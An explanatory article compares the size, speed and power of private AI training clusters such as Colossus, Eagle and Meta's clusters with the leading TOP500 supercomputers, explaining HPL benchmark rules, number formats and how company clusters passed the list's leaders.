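# How private AI training clusters outgrew the supercomputers on the TOP500 list

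## What the TOP500 measures and what an AI training cluster is

The top-ranked supercomputer on the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest, draws about 42 megawatts of electricity. The largest known AI data center, which is not on the list, has about 1,250 megawatts of electrical capacity for its computing hardware alone.

A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors on a fast network, working together on one problem, usually a physical simulation of something like weather, nuclear weapons or protein folding. The TOP500 has ranked these machines every June and November since 1993, and government laboratories have owned most of the leaders. LineShine, at a national center in Shenzhen, China, leads the November 2026 list, whose top ten TOP500 (2026) reports as unchanged since June. Its power in the June table of TOP500 (2026) is 42.22 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates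 the size of AI sites from satellite images and permits, puts Colossus 2, the Memphis, Tennessee, site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, at 1,246 megawatts. That is more than Amazon's New Carlisle site, which still ranked first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) on November 6.

These two power figures do not measure quite the same thing, and neither do the speeds people usually quote for the two kinds of machine.

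### How a machine gets onto the list

A machine's owner runs a benchmark program, High Performance Linpack (HPL), and submits the result to the TOP500. Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500* (2007) lists only two conditions for entry, running the program and scoring among the fastest 500. The TOP500 submission rules (2026) also require that the machine be able to solve a range of scientific problems and stay in service for an extended period, which excludes hardware assembled just to score well. The organizers check a random sample of entries by asking suppliers to put them in touch with the sites.

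Owners normally run HPL on the whole machine. Any entry that follows the standard rules for reporting power must do so, because *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology*, which the EE HPC Working Group wrote with the TOP500, requires the workload to run on all compute nodes.

Taking part in the TOP500 is voluntary, and TOP500 says its ranking covers the most powerful systems "known to us". The Next Platform (2025), a trade publication, named China's national laboratories and the supercomputing center at the University of Illinois as operators that kept their clusters off the list, even where they ran HPL while commissioning them.

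HPL solves *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns. The coefficients form a square table of *n* × *n* random numbers, and the program works through it by a refined version of the elimination that schoolchildren learn: use one equation to remove the first unknown from all the others, use a second to remove the next unknown, and so on, reordering the rows along the way to keep rounding errors small. (The technical name is LU factorization with partial pivoting.) Removing the *k*-th unknown changes about (*n* − *k*)² entries, and each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Adding up 2(*n* − *k*)² over all the unknowns gives about 2/3·*n*³ operations; the work that remains grows only with *n*². The speed is then

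speed = (2/3 · *n*³) / running time

in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A petaflop/s is 10^15 of these and an exaflop/s 10^18.

The machine's owner chooses *n*, the number of equations. The number of operations grows with the cube of *n* but the amount of data only with its square, so the processors spend a larger share of their time calculating when the problem is bigger. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* therefore suggests filling about 80% of the memory. Twenty million equations, for example, need a table of 3.2 petabytes and about 5.3 × 10^21 operations, which take about 40 minutes at LineShine's speed of 2.198 exaflop/s.

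Since the formula assumes a fixed number of operations, the rules forbid methods that use fewer, such as Strassen's fast matrix multiplication. They also forbid solving the system in low precision and then refining the answer (a separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows this), and emulating high-precision arithmetic with integer operations. The ban on emulation can substantially lower a recent chip's score. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) reports that Nvidia's B200 chip reached 34.5 teraflop/s (10^12 FLOP/s) on HPL with its native 64-bit units and 68.4 with emulation, a result the rules would exclude.

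### Measured and peak performance

The TOP500 ranks machines by Rmax, the best speed each one has measured on HPL. It also lists each machine's theoretical peak, Rpeak, which is the number of operations per second all its processors could complete if none of them ever waited for data. TOP500's FAQ calls this a "paper computation". LineShine reaches 80% of its peak on HPL. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, reaches 64%, and Aurora, in fourth, reaches 51%.

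Peak figures are also less reliable than they look. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood points out that Rpeak depends on how the person running the benchmark interprets a chip's theoretical maximum. Lockwood calculated from the June 2024 list that systems built on Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, achieve 36 to 43 teraflop/s per chip on HPL, while Nvidia rates the chip at 67 teraflop/s.

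Almost every speed quoted for an AI cluster is a peak, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed. Comparing that peak with a supercomputer's measured performance overstates the cluster's relative speed, even when both figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, which they seldom are.

HPL makes high scores easier to reach because dense elimination is very regular work. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* states that the result does not reflect a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can".

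### Number formats

A computer stores a floating-point number much as scientific notation does, with a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its significant digits. The 64-bit format has about sixteen decimal digits of precision, the 16-bit formats have two or three, and the 8-bit formats have about one.

Shorter numbers need less chip area and memory. The area of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length, so a 64-bit multiplier, which handles 53 significant bits, needs about twenty times the area of one for standard 16-bit numbers, which handles 11. Each 16-bit number also takes a quarter of the memory and data traffic of a 64-bit number. A chip designer can fit either a few wide multipliers or many narrow ones in the same area, and AI customers want the narrow ones.

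AI training clusters can use low-precision arithmetic because training consists mostly of matrix multiplications. Dongarra and colleagues explain that these tolerate low precision without much loss of accuracy. Training makes a huge number of small, noisy corrections to a model, so a little added rounding error does limited harm. Rounding errors matter more in a simulation of the atmosphere, where each time step starts from the results of the one before, including its errors.

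NVIDIA's H100 datasheet shows the size of the effect, but the advertised 16-bit and 8-bit speeds assume "sparsity", a trick in which the chip skips half of the entries in a matrix because they are zero. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that these speeds are twice those that apply to most uses, so the table also gives the speeds without sparsity.

| H100 (SXM version) | Advertised, teraflop/s | Without sparsity | Relative to 64-bit |
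|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, ordinary units | 34 | 34 | 0.5 |
| 64-bit, matrix units | 67 | 67 | 1 |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 1,979 | 989 | 15 |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 3,958 | 1,979 | 30 |

The gap between 64-bit and 16-bit speed has widened since the H100. Dongarra and colleagues list its successor, the B200, at 40 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 2,250 in 16-bit, a ratio of 56. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026), an engineering paper on optical control, puts the next chip, the B300, at only about 1.2 teraflop/s in 64-bit. Because HPL uses 64-bit arithmetic, a newer AI chip can easily do worse on it than an older one.

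### What an AI cluster is

An AI cluster is a set of AI chips, or accelerators, on a network fast enough for them to share one training run. Nvidia's H100 chips usually sit eight to a server, where NVLink connections move 900 gigabytes per second in and out of each chip. Some newer designs extend these links to a whole rack of 72 chips. Data travels between servers over a slower network, often InfiniBand, which supercomputers also use.

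The network matters because training proceeds in synchronized steps, so one slow chip or congested link can hold up all the others. In each step, every group of chips processes part of a batch of examples and computes how the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, should change. The groups then exchange these changes and add them up, and every copy of the model applies the same update before the next step. A large model does not fit into the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, so it is split across many chips, which must also pass intermediate results to each other during each step.

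Like AI training, HPL runs thousands of processors in step on a single problem, and an AI cluster is a supercomputer in terms of hardware. Microsoft's Eagle, built with H100s and InfiniBand, ranks seventh on the TOP500.

### Cluster, data center, fleet and run

Claims about "the largest" AI system often conflate four different things. Epoch AI uses "data center" for one or more nearby buildings (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart) that share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings need not be networked together. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) defines a cluster more narrowly. The chips must be on one continuous campus, and an entry counts as a single system only if the source clearly implies that a high-bandwidth network connects them. A data center may hold one or more clusters.

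A company's fleet is all its computing power, across all sites. This can mean what it uses or what it owns, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts what a developer uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the computing power they use from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a given site are often secret. A training run is a job in which a number of chips work on one model for weeks or months. It may occupy all or part of a cluster, and developers can also spread it over several sites.

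Colossus 2 is ranked as the largest AI data center, but that ranking doesn't establish how many of its chips have ever worked on the same model. The cluster is the right unit for comparison with the TOP500, since an HPL result also describes one connected machine. However, much of the public evidence is about data centers.

### H100-equivalents

Companies fill their sites with different chips, several generations of Nvidia's along with Google's and Amazon's own designs. To add them up, Epoch AI converts each stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated speed. The conversion uses 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity:

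H100-equivalents = total 8-bit FLOP/s / (1.979 × 10^15)

Epoch AI chose the 8-bit format because, to the best of its knowledge, most leading training runs use it. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s on this scale, but as 0.6 of an H100 in 64-bit arithmetic.

The unit leaves out memory, network speed and everything else that makes useful speed differ from rated speed. Epoch AI says in the notes to its cluster dataset that the unit "isn't a well defined measurement" and gives more of a sense of scale. The dataset uses the highest rating among the 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit formats, so the conversion for older chips without 8-bit units compares speeds in different formats.

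Epoch AI credits Colossus 2 with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 2,900 exaflop/s of peak 8-bit performance across a data center. LineShine's 2.2 exaflop/s is the measured 64-bit speed of a single machine, so the ratio between the two figures, more than 1,300, is meaningless.

### Two kinds of megawatt

The power column of the TOP500 records a machine's average power consumption during the core phase of its HPL run. The column is blank for some machines, including Eagle. The EE HPC WG's measurement rules have three levels of quality. At the strictest, meters cover every subsystem that takes part in the run. At the least strict, the owner can measure a portion of the compute nodes that draws 40 kilowatts and extrapolate. For a machine of LineShine's size, that portion would be a thousandth of the whole. Earlier rules were looser. A study that the group lists in its *HPC System Power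 & Energy Measurement Methodology for Benchmarking* found that they allowed variations of up to 20% from the timing of the measurement alone.

The usual figure for data centers is IT power, the electrical capacity that serves the computing hardware. It excludes cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50%. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of this capacity. The IT power figure is itself an estimate, usually based on the cooling equipment visible outside the buildings or on the number of chips. Epoch AI expects about 80% of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

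Comparing the two directly therefore makes the supercomputer look too small. In a talk, *Exponential Technologies*, Horst Simon (2025), one of the TOP500's founding authors, gave El Capitan's peak electrical power as 34.8 megawatts, against 28.9 during HPL. He tentatively suggested doubling the listed figures to allow for rated capacity, storage and infrastructure. Doubling LineShine's 42 megawatts gives 84. If Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 were also too high by a factor of 1.4, the site would still have about 890 megawatts, more than ten times as much. Differences in definition can change the ratio by a factor of two or three, which matters a good deal for the clusters of 2023 and 2024 but very little for the largest sites of 2026.

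### What "surpass" can mean

A claim that a company's cluster has surpassed the leading supercomputer may refer to 64-bit speed, low-precision speed or electrical power. The TOP500 ranks machines by 64-bit speed on the HPL benchmark, but unless the cluster's owner has published an HPL result, an outsider has to calculate the score from the number of chips. Low-precision speed is closer to what AI training needs, and a fair comparison then uses the supercomputer's own 16-bit or 8-bit speed instead of its HPL score. Electrical power is the hardest of the three to hide, though it doesn't directly measure speed.

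Whether an AI cluster outranks a supercomputer can depend on the measure. Half a million B300 chips would have many times LineShine's low-precision speed and power draw, but their combined 64-bit peak, about 0.6 exaflop/s, would be little more than a quarter of LineShine's measured 64-bit speed.

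## The TOP500 lists from 2018 to 2026 and the company machines on them

The TOP500 has ranked supercomputers by their measured speed on the same benchmark since June 1993, so its 68 editions form an unusually long and consistent record of how fast the largest ones have become. Five machines have led the list since 2018, all of them owned by public research centers. The table shows each machine's speed and power draw on the list where it first took the lead.

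| Machine | First list as No. 1 | Owner | HPL score, petaflop/s | Listed power, megawatts | Gigaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | June 2018 | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | 122 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Fugaku | June 2020 | RIKEN, Japan | 416 | 28.3 | 14.7 |
| Frontier | June 2022 | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | 1,102 | 21.1 | 52.2 |
| El Capitan | November 2024 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | 1,742 | 29.6 | 58.9 |
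| LineShine | June 2026 | National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, China | 2,198 | 42.2 | 52.1 |

Laboratories often tune or extend a machine and then run HPL again. Frontier's score had risen to 1,353 petaflop/s and El Capitan's to 1,809 by the list published in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025).

From Summit to LineShine, the speed of the top-ranked machine grew 18-fold in eight years, or 43% a year, doubling about every 23 months. Power use grew 4.8-fold, or 22% a year, and better efficiency accounts for the remaining factor of 3.75.

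The top machine's speed rose ninefold between June 2018 and June 2022 but only doubled in the next four years, or 19% a year. Its power use also doubled in those four years, so LineShine has almost exactly the same speed per watt as Frontier did at its debut. El Capitan is somewhat more efficient, so the stall in efficiency is partly specific to LineShine. Still, the top machines' speed grew unusually slowly while companies were building their largest AI clusters.

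The power figures are rougher than the speeds. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives 36 megawatts for El Capitan and 29 for Frontier, each about a fifth more than the current list, but its figure of 42 for LineShine matches the list. LineShine therefore draws 42% more power than El Capitan by the list's figures and 17% more by Dongarra's.

The growth rate for power also depends heavily on the starting point. Fugaku already drew 28 megawatts in 2020, and power grew only 7% a year from Fugaku to LineShine.

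### LineShine

LineShine took first place the first time it appeared on the list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes it as the first Chinese system to lead since Sunway TaihuLight in 2017. According to Dongarra, work on the hardware had begun in 2023, but nobody could have learned of the machine from the rankings until its owners submitted a score. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that China has only 18 systems on the November 2026 list, against 163 for the United States. Because China's leading centers stayed off the list for years, that count is a poor measure of the country's computing power.

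LineShine uses only general-purpose processors (CPUs), while the other four machines above one exaflop/s do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators. American export controls had cut the Shenzhen center off from American GPUs, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha. LineShine's designers instead put circuits for matrix multiplication inside the CPUs.

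Each of these LX2 processors has 304 cores and a 64-bit peak of 60.3 teraflop/s at 690 watts. That is close to an H100, which Nvidia rates at 67 teraflop/s and up to 700 watts. But in 16-bit arithmetic, the LX2 reaches only 241 teraflop/s, four times its 64-bit speed, while the H100 reaches 989.

The whole machine has about 22,680 nodes with two processors each, in roughly 90 cabinets. According to Dongarra's report, the HPL problem had 37,647,359 equations. Their coefficients take up 11.3 petabytes, about 87% of the machine's memory, and solving the equations takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations. At LineShine's measured speed, the run would have lasted four and a half hours.

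LineShine's 16-bit peak is about 11 exaflop/s, equal to that of about 11,000 H100s, which was a small cluster by AI industry standards in June 2026. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026) cited experts who thought the result might show China's desire for self-sufficiency in computing more than its standing in the AI race. The 16-bit figure supports their view, at least for this machine.

In a report carried by Fortune (2026), the Associated Press called LineShine and the four machines behind it "the only publicly verified exascale computers in the world". Other machines may well be as fast in 64-bit arithmetic, but they are not publicly verified because their owners have not published an HPL score.

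### The November 2026 list

The next edition added 27 new systems, the lowest number ever "by a wide margin", and the top ten did not change (TOP500, 2026). The headline on the Russian trade site ServerNews translates as "the most boring TOP500 in history, but with a small Chinese surprise".

ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) gives the combined speed of all 500 machines as 19.57 exaflop/s, 4.4% more than in June. In the six months before June, the total grew by 25%, from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). LineShine alone contributed 2.2 exaflop/s, more than half of that increase.

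The fastest new machine on the November list was HANGANG, a South Korean government system with Nvidia chips, which entered in 12th place with 342.6 petaflop/s. A machine now needs 2.857 petaflop/s to make the list, 7.3% more than in June.

Turnover was already low a year earlier. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) counted 45 new machines on the November 2025 list, with a combined 64-bit peak of 1.48 exaflop/s, equal to that of about 22,000 H100s. A single cluster of 100,000 H100s would have four and a half times the peak of all 45 machines combined.

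The organizers connect the low turnover with AI. According to the trade publication Network World, whose report 翁 relays in Chinese, they said that growth has moved to "AI factories", the industry's name for data centers that train and run AI models. They also said that growth has moved from capability systems, built to solve one very large problem as fast as possible, to capacity systems, which handle a large volume of work for many users. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) reports the comment in much the same terms.

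The first half of this explanation is plausible. Scientific centers and AI companies largely want the same hardware. NVIDIA says nearly nine in ten systems new to the June 2026 list use its technology. Tom's Hardware agreed with the organizers, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes the shortage of new systems to AI data centers buying up new hardware. 翁 cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world now has more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power.

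The second half fits AI less well. A data center that answers millions of chatbot users is a capacity system, but a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks is a clear case of capability computing.

The count of new machines on the TOP500 list doesn't show whether a missing machine was never built or was built but not submitted. ServerNews interprets the same figures as a sign that the supercomputer market has matured. Laboratories may also be keeping their machines for longer. Evidence that hardware went to AI companies has to come from those companies' purchases and sites.

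### Company machines on the list

Companies own three of the top ten machines. The fastest of these, HPC7, belongs to Eni, an Italian oil and gas company that also owns HPC6. HPC7 has the same architecture as El Capitan. Energy companies use supercomputers mainly to turn seismic measurements into images of underground rock and to simulate oil and gas reservoirs, so Eni's machines resemble a government laboratory's in purpose as well as design. Amazon, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have no machines in the top ten.

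The list doesn't state how many accelerators a machine has, but its core counts make it possible to work this out. They add the cores of the ordinary processors to the compute units of the accelerators. Each of Eagle's servers has two 48-core processors and eight H100s with 132 compute units each:

2 × 48 + 8 × 132 = 1,152 cores per server

Eagle's entry lists 2,073,600 cores, which corresponds to exactly 1,800 servers, or 14,400 H100s. The same method gives whole numbers for the other company machines in the table, which is a good sign that it works. The method counts only the chips used in the HPL run.

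| Machine | Owner | Rank, June 2026 | HPL score, petaflop/s | Accelerators in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC7 | Eni | 6 | 571.5 | 13,736 AMD MI300A |
| Eagle | Microsoft | 7 | 561.2 | 14,400 Nvidia H100 |
| HPC6 | Eni | 8 | 477.9 | 13,320 AMD MI250X |
| CHIE-4 | SoftBank | 21 | 135.4 | 4,088 Nvidia B200 |
| Portage | Hewlett Packard Enterprise | 85 | 24.5 | 512 AMD MI300A |

Eagle is the largest machine on the list from a company that builds AI clusters. It entered in third place in November 2023 and has since fallen to seventh with the same score. Its 16-bit peak is about 14 exaflop/s, higher than LineShine's, although LineShine is almost four times as fast on HPL.

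CHIE-4, which belongs to the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank, is a more extreme case. Its HPL score is 6% of LineShine's, but its 16-bit peak is more than 80% of LineShine's. It ranks 21st on HPL and seventh on HPL-MxP.

Eagle was only a small part of Microsoft's computing power even when it was new. In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had added thirty times Eagle's power to its cloud in the preceding six months. The list recorded little of this growth, which was across Microsoft's fleet rather than in a single cluster. Colossus 2, the largest known site, has about a hundred times as many H100-equivalents as Eagle has H100s.

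Nvidia's own entries are smaller still. Its Eos machine entered the list in ninth place in November 2023 with 121.4 petaflop/s and a core count that corresponds to 3,328 H100s. In the same month, Nvidia published an AI training benchmark result from 10,752 H100s in Eos. The listed score therefore came from less than a third of the hardware Nvidia called Eos.

The remaining AI machines on the list mostly belong to cloud providers, telecommunications companies and national projects. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, which uses the November 2025 list, names the cloud companies Nebius, Core42 and Yotta, the telecommunications companies NTT and Telus, and the translation company DeepL. HPE (2025), which built El Capitan and Frontier, says two of that edition's new systems are "sovereign AI factories", or AI data centers that a country wants under its own control. One became the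 most powerful listed system in Canada and the other the most powerful in Central Asia.

Dell built Maximus-01, Core42's machine in the United States. The Next Platform gives its peak as 251.2 petaflop/s, which could come from fewer than 4,000 H100s. The "Chinese surprise" in ServerNews' headline was also a company machine, a cloud system that China Telecom built with accelerators from the Chinese chipmaker MetaX.

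These machines are all much smaller than the leading AI clusters, so they are a poor guide to how large such clusters have become.

### Government machines for AI

Some governments have also bought AI chips. JUPITER Booster, the German machine in fifth place, ran HPL on 23,536 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, which each combine a processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. Its 16-bit peak is about twice LineShine's, and it has more AI chips than Eagle.

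The US Department of Energy, which owns El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, has begun to order machines primarily for AI. Lux, at Oak Ridge, entered the November 2026 list in 14th place. It is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the department and the chipmaker AMD, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026).

Lux uses AMD's MI355X chips. AMD rates each at about 79 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 2,500 in 16-bit, compared with 123 and 981 for the MI300A chips in El Capitan. The department accepted less 64-bit speed per chip in return for two and a half times the 16-bit speed. Lux ranks below HANGANG, so its HPL score is less than a sixth of LineShine's.

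Solstice would be far larger, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. The department announced it in October 2025. ITPro reports that Solstice and a second machine, Equinox, will be at Argonne National Laboratory and use hardware from Oracle and Nvidia. In November 2026 Argonne's highest-ranked machine was still Aurora, in fourth place, but some or all of Solstice could be running without appearing on the list, since the laboratory does not have to submit a score.

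If Solstice uses B200s, its 16-bit peak will be about 225 exaflop/s, some twenty times LineShine's. It would have about 230,000 H100-equivalents, far more than any machine now in the top ten but only about a sixth of Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2, a site that one company already has. The technology would not stop a government from matching the companies, but Solstice is the largest AI machine that the US government has announced.

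Solstice's place on the TOP500 would depend on which Blackwell chip it uses. Dongarra and colleagues reported 34.5 teraflop/s per B200 on HPL. At that rate, 100,000 B200s would reach about 3.4 exaflop/s and easily take first place, even after some loss from running at that scale. The same number of B300s would have a 64-bit peak of about 120 petaflop/s, which is less than CHIE-4 reached on HPL with 4,088 B200s.

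## Calculations from chip counts: when company clusters passed the list's leaders

Most companies never submit their AI clusters to the TOP500, but many announce how many chips a cluster has. The chip count and the manufacturer's datasheet are enough for rough estimates of speed and power:

peak speed = number of chips × rated speed per chip

power = number of chips × power per installed chip

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated speed from chip counts for a dataset of about 500 machines, using the chips' performance ratings without sparsity.

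An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts by itself, but the power of an installed chip also includes its share of the server's processors, memory, fans and network equipment. A server with eight B200s draws a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip (NVIDIA, 2026). Pilz and colleagues estimate 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips of the H100's generation, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. If cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%, the computing hardware needs 1 to 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which is the closest match to the power column of the TOP500.

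Speed is harder to compare because each chip has several ratings. In September 2024 SpaceXAI, then called xAI, announced Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. heise online's *xAI has apparently completed the world's fastest supercomputer* put the cluster's 64-bit peak at 3.4 exaflop/s, using the rating for the H100's ordinary arithmetic units. *Colossus versus El Capitan*, on John D. Cook's blog, calculated 6 exaflop/s from a conservative 64-bit rating for the matrix units, and NVIDIA's full rating of 67 teraflop/s per chip gives 6.7. For 8-bit arithmetic, heise online calculated 396 exaflop/s assuming sparsity; without it the figure is 198. These figures all use the same chip count, so a fair comparison has to match both the type of arithmetic unit and the number format.

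### From OpenAI's first cluster to Meta's

In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI. It said the machine would rank among the top five in the world, but never submitted an HPL score for it. Russinovich identifies the chips in *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation* as V100s, which are two generations older than Nvidia's H100. Summit, which led the TOP500 at the time, had 27,648 V100s. Because both machines used the same chip, OpenAI's cluster had 36% as many GPUs as Summit and about 36% of their peak speed in every number format.

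Microsoft delivered OpenAI's next cluster, which trained GPT-4, in 2022. Neither company has said how many A100s, the chips between the V100 and the H100, it contained. According to Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers*, Microsoft came closest to doing so in a 2024 talk, when it compared the 2020 machine to a shark, the 2022 machine to an orca and their successor to a whale.

In October 2026, a dealer on eBay offered 2,400 used servers with 19,200 A100s, which gave a better clue to the size of Microsoft's A100 clusters. The parts list included a network card that Microsoft uses in its Azure cloud, and Lockwood suspects the servers came from a Microsoft supercomputer in Iowa. According to an NVIDIA white paper, the H100's 16-bit speed is three times the A100's, so 19,200 A100s would have a 16-bit peak of about 6 exaflop/s.

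That was less than half of Frontier's 16-bit peak, but Frontier only took the lead in June 2022. The previous leader, Fugaku, which has no accelerators, had a 16-bit peak of about 2 exaflop/s. If Microsoft had 19,200 A100s working together before June 2022, it passed Fugaku in 16-bit speed and then fell behind Frontier.

Google may also have passed Fugaku. insideHPC's *Google Cloud Says TPU-Powered Machine Learning Hub Delivers 9 Exaflops Aggregate Power* (2022) reported that Google announced a machine learning hub in May 2022 with a total peak of 9 exaflop/s. The hub used TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in pods of 4,096 that reached 1.1 exaflop/s each. In 16-bit arithmetic, the hub was more than four times as fast as Fugaku, but a single pod was only about half as fast. Because the total covers a whole data center, it does not necessarily show that any one cluster passed Fugaku.

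From November 2023, the owners' announcements give firmer numbers. The table compares four company systems with the two machines that led the TOP500 at the time. The 64-bit peaks are for matrix units. The power figures for Frontier and El Capitan are published, and those for the H100 clusters assume 1 to 1.25 kilowatts per chip.

| System | Date | Chips | 16-bit peak, exaflop/s | 64-bit peak, exaflop/s | Power, megawatts |
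|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | June 2022 | 37,888 AMD MI250X | 14.5 | 3.6 | 21–25 |
| Google's training job | November 2023 | 50,944 TPU v5e | 10.0 | no rating | no figure |
| Eagle | November 2023 | 14,400 Nvidia H100 | 14.2 | 1.0 | 14–18 |
| Meta's clusters, each | March 2024 | 24,576 Nvidia H100 | 24.3 | 1.6 | 25–31 |
| Colossus | September 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 | 98.9 | 6.7 | 100–125 |
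| El Capitan | November 2024 | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 43.7 | 5.5 | 30–35 |

Google announced what it believed was the largest publicly disclosed training job for a language model. Anantharaman (2023), in *Google Cloud demonstrates the world's largest distributed training job*, pointed out that the job used more AI chips than Frontier had. Google's cluster had a third more chips but about 30% less 16-bit speed, because a TPU v5e has a 16-bit rating of 197 teraflop/s, about half of the 383 that AMD gives for Frontier's MI250X.

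Eagle and Frontier were close in 16-bit speed, and which was faster depends on how many of Frontier's chips are counted. With all 37,888, Frontier was 2% faster. But its core count on the lists before November 2024 corresponds to 36,864 chips in the HPL run. Those chips have a 16-bit peak of 14.1 exaflop/s, just below Eagle's 14.2.

Microsoft also had more H100s than it used for Eagle's score. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said in a talk quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft deploying equivalent of five 561 petaflops supercomputers every month* that the 14,400 chips were "just a fraction of the ultimate scale of that supercomputer". A cluster with a few hundred more H100s would have been ahead of Frontier on either count. But "ultimate scale" may include chips that Microsoft had yet to install, so we can't tell from the remark whether the whole machine was already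 faster than Frontier in November 2023.

There is no tie in 8-bit arithmetic, because the TPU v5e and the H100 both work twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, whereas AMD gives the MI250X the same rating for 8-bit integers as for 16-bit numbers. That puts Google's cluster at 20 exa-operations per second and Eagle at 28, against 14.5 for Frontier, so two company systems had passed the leader by this measure in November 2023. The comparison has some practical meaning because Google ran part of its job with 8-bit integers.

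A company cluster first took a clear lead in 16-bit speed no later than March 2024. That month, Meta (2024) announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each and said that one was already training Llama 3. Each cluster had a 16-bit peak two-thirds higher than Frontier's. The clusters must have been running for some time before Meta announced them.

Each of Meta's clusters had less than half of Frontier's peak performance in 64-bit arithmetic but probably needed slightly more power. Their computing hardware needed 25 to 31 megawatts at peak, but AI sites typically average only 60 to 80% of their capacity, so actual consumption may have been no higher than Frontier's.

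### Colossus and El Capitan

Colossus was far ahead of Frontier by every measure in the table, but two months later a stronger supercomputer, El Capitan, took first place on the TOP500. El Capitan has 44,544 MI300A chips, each combining a CPU and a GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer*.

The obvious way to compare their 64-bit speeds is to set Colossus's calculated peak beside the one in the November 2024 list, where TOP500 (2024) gives El Capitan 2.746 exaflop/s:

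Colossus: 100,000 × 67 teraflop/s = 6.7 exaflop/s

El Capitan: 2.746 exaflop/s, as listed

This makes Colossus 2.4 times as fast. The post on John D. Cook's blog makes nearly the same comparison, with 6 exaflop/s for Colossus.

However, the two figures are for different kinds of arithmetic unit. El Capitan's entry has 11,039,616 cores. Each MI300A has 24 processor cores and 228 GPU compute units, so the entry corresponds to 43,808 chips, and the listed peak works out to 62.7 teraflop/s per chip. AMD rates the MI300A's ordinary 64-bit units at 61.3 teraflop/s and its matrix units at 122.6. The listed peak is evidently based on the rating for the ordinary units, plus a little for the processor cores, while the 6.7 exaflop/s figure for Colossus is based on the rating for its chips' matrix units.

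With the same kind of unit on both sides, the gap nearly closes:

| 64-bit peak, exaflop/s | Colossus | El Capitan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary units | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Matrix units | 6.7 | 5.5 | 1.2 |

Colossus was therefore about a quarter faster than El Capitan in peak 64-bit speed, and nearly twice as fast as Frontier. Its lead on HPL might have been larger, since Lockwood estimates that all 100,000 chips would score about 3.8 exaflop/s, against El Capitan's 1.742. Colossus is the first company cluster known to have passed the list's leader in 64-bit speed. It did so in September 2024, six months after Meta's announcement and ten months after Eagle's debut.

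The 16-bit comparison is simpler because the H100 and the MI300A have almost identical ratings, 989 and 981 teraflop/s:

Colossus: 100,000 × 989 teraflop/s = 98.9 exaflop/s

El Capitan: 44,544 × 981 teraflop/s = 43.7 exaflop/s

Colossus had 2.3 times El Capitan's 16-bit speed because it had more chips. El Capitan was 1.8 times as fast as each of Meta's clusters. On paper, El Capitan, the American government's newest supercomputer, was therefore very large in late 2024 even by the AI industry's standards.

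Colossus had its biggest advantage in power draw. Its H100s alone could draw 70 megawatts, and all its computing hardware together could draw 100 to 125. El Capitan averaged 29.6 megawatts during its HPL run and needs about 35 at full load, half of what Colossus's H100s alone could draw. Aurora ranked third in speed but drew more power than either of the two machines ahead of it, and its listed 38.7 megawatts is still well below 70. If Meta's clusters did not pass the list's leader in power draw in March 2024, Colossus did in September, provided most of its chips were running.

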